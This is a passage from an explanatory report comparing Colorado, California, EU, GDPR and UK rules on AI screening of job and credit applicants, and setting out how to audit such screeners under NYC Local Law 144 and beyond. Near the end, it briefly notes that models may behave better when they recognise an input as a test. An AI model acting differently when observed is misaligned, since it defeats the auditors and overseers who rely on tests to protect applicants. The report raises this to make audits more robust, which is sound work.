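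Business groups objected to the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, argued that the October draft confused correlation with causation. Under that draft, the presumption depended partly on whether the output matched the decision, so it would apply even to a reviewer who had reached the same conclusion independently. This criticism is fair, but an applicant cannot know how the recruiter reached the decision, while the employer can keep records, so it seems reasonable to require the employer to produce the evidence.

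The Chamber also asked for at least twelve months to comply, and wanted companies to disclose categories of data sources rather than name each one. It opposed a provision that would let people obtain their final scores, arguing that the scores could reveal how a proprietary model works. In July the technology trade group CCIA (2026) had already complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's. Consumer groups thought the rules were too weak. EPIC, a privacy organisation that commented with two other groups, called the draft a positive step but warned that it would let companies avoid responsibility for harm.

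### The enforcement pause

Colorado's attorney general can't enforce the Act yet. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) describes the department's involvement as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under a December 2025 executive order. In April, with Colorado's agreement, a magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the 2024 law, or any replacement enacted in that legislative session, while xAI seeks a preliminary injunction.

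Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the bar on enforcement covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request. If the insurer fails to notify Lund on 3 March and the court rules on 1 April, the state can't pursue that failure, even after the bar ends. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. If that period began on 19 November, the deadline is 17 December, but it may begin later because the rules weren't yet final.

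### California

California's regulations on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy act, also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover fewer organisations than Colorado's Act, which has no minimum size and also applies to nonprofits. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California's rules cover a business only if it has annual revenue of roughly $28 million or more, processes personal information from at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earns more than half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information.

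California's regulations also apply only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if there is human involvement, meaning someone knows how to interpret the output, analyses it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

The same hiring system can therefore fall under one state's rules and not the other's. Suppose the insurer's recruiter understands the scores, reads every résumé and can overrule the model, but uses the score to decide close cases. Her involvement takes the system outside California's regulations, but Colorado's Act still applies because the score affects who gets an interview. A company that lets software reject freelance programmers with nobody involved may be covered in California but not in Colorado. California's regulations include independent contracting, while Colorado's employment provisions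 cover only work that may create an employer-employee relationship.

If California's regulations apply, Lund gets more information in advance than she would in Colorado. When or before the insurer collects her data, it must tell her which kinds of information affect the output, how it will use the output and what part a human plays. After the decision, she can ask how the system processed her data, what output it gave and how the insurer used it. The regulations don't mention correction, but the privacy act has a separate right to correct data.

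Lund may also be able to opt out of the automated decision. A business must generally allow this or let people appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. An employer also doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it uses the system solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. This condition comes close to requiring evidence of validity, which few employers using a language model are likely to have. The exception may also not cover a model that marks Lund down for doubts about her commitment, because that is not obviously a judgment of her ability.

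California's regulations will probably help Roth less, even though they cover lending decisions. The state's privacy act exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already covers, which probably includes his loan application. Colorado's Act covers some data that California exempts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

### The EU's AI Act

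The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems before they are used to judge anyone. It classifies a system as high-risk if employers use it to filter applications or evaluate candidates, universities use it to decide admissions, or lenders use it to assess individuals' creditworthiness. The credit category excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must manage the system's risks, check the quality of the training data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell people that it uses the system to make or assist decisions about them. Before a bank uses a high-risk system to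 score people, it must also assess the effects on their fundamental rights.

An employer that writes a prompt for a general-purpose chatbot to score applicants may have changed the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one. It would then become a provider, even though it didn't build the system. A provider's duties are much heavier than a deployer's, which is a good reason for a small employer not to improvise a screening tool.

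These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and credit. When a high-risk system plays a role in a decision that significantly affects someone, the Act also gives that person a right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That right depends on the high-risk classification, so in practice it probably won't apply until the postponed date either.

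Two bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One prohibits social scoring, in which an organisation rates people over time by their social behaviour or personality and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour justifies. A bank would risk breaking this ban if it refused an applicant a loan because a model scored him poorly for his posts about football, but not if it used ordinary credit scoring based on relevant financial records.

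The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons, and the European Commission's guidelines apply the ban to job candidates too. It covers only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice. An interview tool therefore may not infer from a candidate's voice that she is anxious. The ban doesn't cover a language model that reads the interview transcript and calls her unenthusiastic, though that judgment may harm her as much.

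### Article 22 of the GDPR

Until December 2027, Lund and Roth would have to rely mainly on older EU law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's preamble gives the examples of recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusal of online credit. An organisation may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person must be able to reach a human, give their view and contest the decision.

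Lenders often buy a score from another company, so it can be unclear which of them made the decision. In the *SCHUFA* case, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the German credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but kept the details secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could avoid Article 22 because the lender made the final decision, and the lender might be unable to explain a score it hadn't calculated.

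In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data to reach its result. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result could be. If a company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

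Roth might therefore learn that the bank would have approved him if he owed €3,000 less. The bank can calculate this exactly if it uses a scoring formula. If it uses a language model, it could change the debt in his file and run the model again, but it would need many runs because the model's answers vary.

Since 20 November 2026, EU consumer credit law has also given Roth the right to ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review if automated processing played a part in assessing his creditworthiness, even if the process wasn't fully automated. This applies to consumer loans like his, but not to mortgages.

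Article 22 may not cover Lund if a recruiter genuinely made the decision. She can still use the GDPR's general rights to obtain her personal data and correct mistakes in it. In *Nowak* (2017), the court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data, and the same reasoning should cover a model's comments on a résumé. But the court also held that the right of correction doesn't let candidates change wrong answers after the exam. Lund would probably find it just as hard to correct a low score she merely disagrees with.

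The United Kingdom has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since the Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally automate significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, get a human to intervene and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. In the UK, Lund could challenge an automated rejection but usually couldn't object to the use of automation.

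### Users of online platforms

Colorado's Act excludes content moderation, but the EU's Digital Services Act gives fairly strong rights to users whose posts or accounts are moderated. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account because of illegal content or a breach of its terms must generally give the user specific reasons. These must include the facts it relied on and whether it used automation to detect the content or make the decision. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints for at least six months after the decision. Qualified staff must supervise the responses, and the platform can't leave them to software alone. The user can also go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions don't bind the platform.

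The law also covers judging an account by its history. Platforms must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, after a warning. In deciding, they must consider how serious the violations were, the proportion of the user's posts that broke the law and, where possible, the user's intentions. A fixed limit of three violations in 90 days doesn't account for that proportion. A platform could ask a language model to assess intentions, but models tend to judge motives too generously.

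### Human review, summaries and rankings

Under these laws, Lund may have a right to human review after a decision, but human review before the decision can deprive her of rights, because a system with enough human involvement falls outside California's regulations, Article 22 and the UK rules on automated decisions. Employers therefore have an incentive to describe a brief glance as a review.

To prevent token human review, European guidelines on Article 22 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied the article to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, because it found the human role little more than symbolic. Rules in Colorado and California also focus on what the reviewer read and could change. None of these tests measures whether reviewers correct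 the model's errors, and people often follow a recommendation even when they have the authority to reject it.

The AI Act differs in that it requires human oversight and doesn't exempt a system for having it. It exempts some systems that only do preparatory or narrow procedural work, but never those that profile people. Profiling includes using personal data to predict someone's reliability or performance at work. A tool that copies dates and job titles from Lund's résumé into a database may be exempt, but one that summarises her as "a strong, reliable candidate" is probably profiling her. That phrase also looks like an inference under Colorado's Act, so the insurer can't safely assume that a tool is exempt because the vendor calls it a summariser.

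| Law | Model only summarises the facts | Model scores or ranks, and a person decides | Model rejects people with nobody involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Not covered | Covered if the output affects the decision | Covered |
| California | Not covered | Covered unless the person's involvement meets the three-part test | Covered if the business is large enough |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | May be exempt | Covered | Covered |
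| GDPR, Article 22 | Not covered | Covered if the human role is only a formality; a bought-in score may count if the decision draws strongly on it | Covered |
| United Kingdom | Not covered by the rules on automated decisions | Covered if human involvement isn't meaningful | Covered |

A ranking can also put one applicant in the middle column and another in the last. If the insurer's recruiter opens only the highest-ranked files and Lund's isn't among them, the insurer probably can't cite the recruiter's work on the shortlist as evidence that a human decided her case.

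## How to audit a model that judges people

Few laws require an organisation to have an outsider test a model that judges people. New York City's Local Law 144 does so for hiring and promotion, but the test is narrow, and an employer that wants to know whether its model judges applicants well has to do much more.

### New York's Local Law 144

The city passed the law in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the law can cover tools that use almost any statistical or AI method, so a language model that scores applicants should qualify. The law applies only if the employer uses the tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, that means relying on the output alone, giving it more weight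 than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds.

Suppose the insurer is filling Teresa Lund's analyst job in New York. If a program invites everyone who scores above 70, the law applies. If a recruiter gives the score the same weight as her own reading of the file, the law probably doesn't apply. The insurer decides for itself which description fits. Colorado's new law would cover both arrangements.

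An employer with a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it every year and must post a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also notify candidates 10 business days before using the tool, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The notice lists the qualifications and characteristics that the tool assesses and includes instructions for requesting an alternative process or an accommodation. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

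For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool advances. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Then

impact ratio = the group's rate ÷ the rate of the group with the highest rate.

This is the same calculation as in the four-fifths rule. The auditor does it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and may leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and keep using the tool without breaking it, though the employer would risk a discrimination claim.

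### What employers have published

Few employers seem to publish audit reports or notices. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found 14 audit reports and 12 notices. An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a report is breaking the law, doesn't use such tools, or has decided that its tool isn't covered. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this uncertainty.

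The most thorough study is *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for stronger rules. The team spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, in 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024. These covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. For 25 reports from 2023, the team found just 13 follow-ups from 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year that the tool stays in use.

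In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.80, the four-fifths threshold. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, not by sex alone. An earlier study of 13 reports found that 96 per cent of individual ratios were above 0.80. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to place the audit in the 53 per cent.

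The data behind the ratios were often poor. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can post an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data instead. Some audits used randomly generated applicant scores, which provide no information about the tool.

In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 100 of 500 men and 100 of 500 women, and another 300 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio would be 1.00. If all 300 were women and the tool rejected them all, the women's rate would be 100 of 800, or 12.5 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.63. Under this kind of worst-case assumption, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios they could check might have been below 0.80. The figure was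 28 per cent when they instead assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones demographically.

### Enforcement

DCWP's commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first" and said it had received few complaints.

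The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Hoodline (2026) reports that DCWP received only two complaints about hiring tools in that time. Applicants may not have known how to complain, or may have tried and failed. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75 per cent never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

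Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to consult the city's technology office and to ask for demonstrations of tools, but declined to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. That is a serious gap, because applicants rarely know that a model scored them, let alone whether anyone audited it.

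The agency became more aggressive in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a larger budget, more staff, a new research and analytics division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm lists algorithmic decisions among his early priorities and advises companies to make an inventory of their automated hiring tools. A bill before the City Council would create an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. The audit requirement doesn't seem to have changed, so stricter enforcement would mainly produce more audits of the same kind.

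### Duties elsewhere

Other places mostly leave testing to the organisation that uses or builds the tool.

| Place | Main duties | Outside audit | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Yearly test for gaps by sex and race or ethnicity | Required | Summary |
| Illinois | Notify people; avoid discriminatory effects | Not required | None |
| California | Keep records for four years; assess privacy risks | Not required | None |
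| Colorado, from 2027 | Disclose the model's role; correct errors; offer human review | Not required | None |
| EU, from December 2027 | Manage risks, check training data, document and oversee the system | Not usually required for hiring or credit | None |

Illinois proposed rules for the details of the notice but had postponed them as of June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). California doesn't require employers to test for bias, but its courts can consider the quality of any testing, which gives employers some reason to do it well. In New York, employers can satisfy the law with any test that produces the required ratios.

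In the EU, the provider of a hiring or credit system will usually check its own compliance. The EU requirements are much broader than New York's and include accuracy and human oversight, but applicants and researchers will see little of the evidence of compliance.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

An impact ratio doesn't show whether a screener's verdicts are stable or whether its criteria are relevant to the job. A screener that tossed a coin for each applicant would do very well in a New York audit, because every group would pass at about the same rate and every ratio would be close to 1. It would still be useless to the employer, and about half of the applicants would get a different verdict if it were run again.

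The ratios cover only sex and race or ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50, or everyone who disclosed a disability, and still have perfect ratios.

Pooling results across jobs can hide harm even to groups that the law covers. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 White applicants for finance jobs. Overall, it advances 80 of 200 applicants from each group, so the ratio of the Black selection rate to the White selection rate is 1.00, even though the ratio for finance jobs is 0.50.

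In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani and Bana (2026) analysed 4 million real applications, all screened by one vendor's algorithms, and calculated the results for each position separately. About 26 per cent of Black applicants' applications, and 15 per cent of Asian applicants', went to positions where the tool had an adverse impact on their group by US standards. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports that about 40,000 more applications would have gone forward if the tool had advanced these groups at the same rate as the most favoured one. The summary of Bommasani and Bana's paper doesn't identify the algorithms as language models, but the same calculations can be used for any screener.

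They also followed individuals across employers. Of the people who applied to 10 positions, 4 per cent were recommended for rejection from all 10, which is more than chance would produce. An audit of one employer can't detect this, because each employer sees only one of the 10 rejections.

### Deciding what to test

A fuller audit starts with a written description of the decision, which for the insurer might be "who gets an interview for the reporting analyst job". The insurer then records everything that affects the verdict, including the model's version and settings, the exact prompt, the software that extracts text from résumés, the answer format, the cutoff and what the recruiter sees. Roy and colleagues treat readiness for use as a property of this whole configuration, not of the model alone.

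The insurer should also write down why each criterion matters for the job. The screener fails at this stage if nobody can explain why "commitment" is on the list, or if the records lack the detail needed to repeat the assessment that gave Lund a 74. No law sets pass marks for the remaining tests, so the insurer has to choose its own, preferably before it sees any results.

### Testing competence and stability

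Next, the auditor uses the insurer's own job advertisements to write pairs of résumés in which one applicant is clearly better. Castleman and colleagues point out that auditors can write new pairs from new advertisements, so the model can't have learned the answers in training. A person still has to check the pairs. When the researchers reviewed 80 of their own pairs, they removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top.

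With 200 pairs, the insurer might require 190 correct choices. It should also check which choices were wrong. If all ten mistakes involved missing SQL, the screener fails even with 190 correct, because it can't recognise the main requirement of the job.

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) adds two precautions. The auditor should have one model write the résumés and a model from a different developer judge them, because models tend to favour their own prose. Some of the résumés should also come from people who plainly don't fit the job. Without them, the audit can detect a screener that demotes good applicants but will miss one that promotes unsuitable ones.

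The auditor then submits the same files again, unchanged. Suppose Lund's average score is 74, with a standard deviation of 6 points from run to run. If the scores follow a bell curve, she will fall below the cutoff of 70 in about one run in four. The insurer could require that no more than, say, 5 per cent of past files cross the cutoff between two runs. Most of the files that cross will have scores near the cutoff, and for scores in that range the insurer can average several runs or have a recruiter decide.

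The auditor repeats identical requests before testing presentation, to establish a baseline. If 4 per cent of decisions change when the auditor only repeats the request, and 11 per cent change when the layout changes too, the layout accounts for roughly 7 points of the flip rate. The screener fails if that extra share exceeds the insurer's limit. It also fails if swapping two candidates changes the winner, or if a yes-or-no question and a score would shortlist substantially different people. Vohra and Ravikiran warn that clearing a model in one answer format does not clear it in others, so an insurer that switches from scores to rankings has to test the rankings.

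### Testing for bias

For the bias test, the auditor makes pairs of résumés that differ only in a cue to the applicant's identity. Auditors usually vary the name, but names don't cover age, disability or dialect. Graduation dates can suggest age, and a line about a disability organisation can suggest disability. The insurer would also want to vary the reason for a career gap, given what happened to Lund. Both versions of a cue must appear on the same set of résumés, or a difference in qualifications may look like bias.

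Yashwant and colleagues tested cues to sex, age, place of residence, language and disability on 100 invented candidates for five jobs. Their system ranks résumés by their similarity to the job description and doesn't write verdicts. They used nine measures and marked each result pass, investigate or fail. Average scores and shortlists stayed within the limits, but the results for how far candidates moved in the ranking and for ranking quality were borderline. One borderline result occurred in the neutral version, which had no identity cues.

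Most of the team works for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. Their reports compare each result with a strict threshold for researchers and a looser one for executives and lawyers. They label the looser one clearly, but executives and lawyers decide whether to keep using a tool, so they most need the strict result.

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the auditor has the model score 600 matched pairs, and the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 6 points. The standard error, which measures how much the average difference would vary between audits of this size, is

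6 ÷ √600 ≈ 0.245 points.

The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × 0.245, or about 0.48 points. If the audit finds an average gap of 0.30 points, the plausible range runs from −0.18 to 0.78.

The insurer also needs to know how large a gap the audit would probably catch. By convention, researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real gap, which they call 80 per cent power. The smallest gap that meets this standard is

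(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.245 ≈ 0.69 points.

A real gap of 0.48 points would go undetected about half the time. The auditor needs four times as many pairs, or 2,400, to halve the detectable gap. Dividing the 600 pairs equally among four groups leaves 150 for each, which doubles the detectable gap within each group to about 1.4 points.

These figures apply only if the pairs are independent. An auditor can produce 600 pairs by putting 50 pairs of names on each of 12 résumés, but the result may not hold for other résumés. Vohra and Ravikiran used 12 base profiles in each field and acknowledge this limit in their audit.

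Suppose the insurer decided in advance that a gap of 1 point would matter. A range of −0.18 to 0.78 passes, because it excludes a gap that large. An estimate of 0.70, with a range of 0.22 to 1.18, is inconclusive because the range includes 1, so the auditor needs more pairs. An estimate of 1.80 fails, because its whole range is above 1. Many audits would count any result that isn't statistically significant as a pass, which rewards employers for testing too few applicants.

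A planted control checks the analysis itself. A colleague takes a copy of the results and lowers one group's scores by 1 point, without telling the analyst which group. If the analyst's estimate doesn't move by about a point, the analysis has a fault, such as mixed-up labels or missing answers. The audit has then failed, and its finding about the model is unreliable.

### From a gap in scores to a gap in interviews

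Even a gap of one or two points on a 100-point scale can do harm, depending on the cutoff. Suppose one group's scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and an equally qualified group scores slightly lower. The table shows the percentage of each group that passes.

| Cutoff | First group | Second group, 0.69 points lower | Ratio | Second group, 2 points lower | Ratio |
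|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 0.94 | 42.1 | 0.84 |
| 70 | 15.9 | 14.3 | 0.90 | 11.5 | 0.73 |
| 80 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.85 | 1.4 | 0.61 |

With a cutoff of 70, the second group loses more than a quarter of its interviews to a gap of 2 points. The ratio gets worse as the employer becomes more selective, because the tail of a bell curve thins out quickly.

The table also shows a weakness in New York's rule for scoring tools. The rule compares each group's share of scores above the median, which is close to the first row. For the 2-point gap, an auditor would report a ratio of about 0.84, but an employer that interviewed only people scoring above 80 would have a ratio of 0.61. For this reason, Gerchick and colleagues recommend measuring disparities across the whole range of scores.

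### Testing the system in use

Tests with invented applicants don't measure what happens to real ones, so the auditor also needs the insurer's selection rates by race and sex. These should be calculated separately for each job, at the cutoff the insurer uses, with a line for applicants who didn't state their race or sex. A screener that treated matched pairs equally may still select one group at a much lower rate than another, perhaps because it penalises career gaps and more women have them. The screener fails if the gap is clear and the insurer has no evidence that the criterion behind it predicts good work.

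Human review needs its own test. The auditor could add 40 invented files to the recruiters' normal work, 20 of them with a score 20 points too low. The review fails if recruiters reject strong candidates with false low scores much more often than equally strong candidates with correct scores. The insurer should tell recruiters it runs such tests from time to time, but not which files are invented. It should also read a random sample of the real files the model rejected.

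Audit results apply only to the configuration that was tested. An insurer that rewrites its prompt every three months can comply with New York's yearly schedule while using three versions that nobody has tested. The insurer could run a shorter set of tests, perhaps 200 files that cover each kind of problem, after every change to the model, prompt, cutoff or text-extraction software. The new version would fail if it changed more verdicts than a repeat run of the old one would and the insurer couldn't show that the changes were improvements. Vendors would have to announce their updates so that insurers knew when to test. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports gave no version number.

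### Access and independence

In New York, the employer is legally responsible for the audit, but the vendor usually controls the system. Local Law 144 doesn't specify what an auditor may see, and Gerchick and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors described serious trouble getting the data they needed. For most of the tests above, an auditor only needs to submit files through the same route as real applications and record the answers. To find out why a model penalises someone, the auditor may need to examine the model's internal activity. A vendor could allow that through a controlled connection without handing over the model.

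Data on applicants' race or disability are harder to get, because people can decline to state them, and some have good reason to. Tests on invented people need no one's personal data, so an outside researcher or a small employer can run them.

An auditor with no stake in the tool may still not be independent, because the company that wants a good result usually chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor declared whether tools had "passed", sometimes when most applicants' demographic data were missing. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. An unhappy client can look for a more lenient auditor, and an auditor can choose the data or time period that gives the best ratios. Licensing auditors would help somewhat, as would having the regulator assign them or at least requiring employers to register every audit they commission, including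 unfavorable ones.

Models may also behave better when an input is recognisable as a test. An auditor can reduce this risk by disguising the matched applications, as Vohra and Ravikiran did, and sending them through the live system in the same format as real applications. If the obvious and disguised tests give different results, the disguised ones deserve more weight.

### Whether publication helps applicants

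One argument for publishing audits is that nearly everything known about Local Law 144 comes from published ones. For example, the comptroller's staff used researchers' lists of published audits to find potential violations that the city had missed.

Critics reply that publication mostly helps employers look responsible. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Employers can also choose what to reveal. Researchers described by Consumer Reports suspected that companies posted good audits and withheld bad ones, because lawyers may consider it safer to break Local Law 144 than to publish evidence that could be used in a discrimination suit. With little enforcement, that advice would have been sound. DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers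 review their audits under legal privilege, which could keep unfavourable findings from plaintiffs.

The critics seem right about applicants. If Lund found the insurer's summary, she might learn that women have an impact ratio of 0.93 across several employers and dozens of jobs. She wouldn't learn how the tool treats career gaps, whether it would give her the same score tomorrow or whether the score predicts anything. A more useful summary would give results for her kind of job at the cutoff the insurer uses, and the share of verdicts that change on a second run.

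Employers won't publish better audit summaries if honest results expose them to legal risk and publishing nothing has almost no consequences. Gerchick and colleagues propose requiring employers to file an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and having the regulator keep all the audits in one public place. An employer could then no longer withhold a bad audit and keep using the tool, though it could still look for a lenient auditor unless the regulator also controlled who did the audits.
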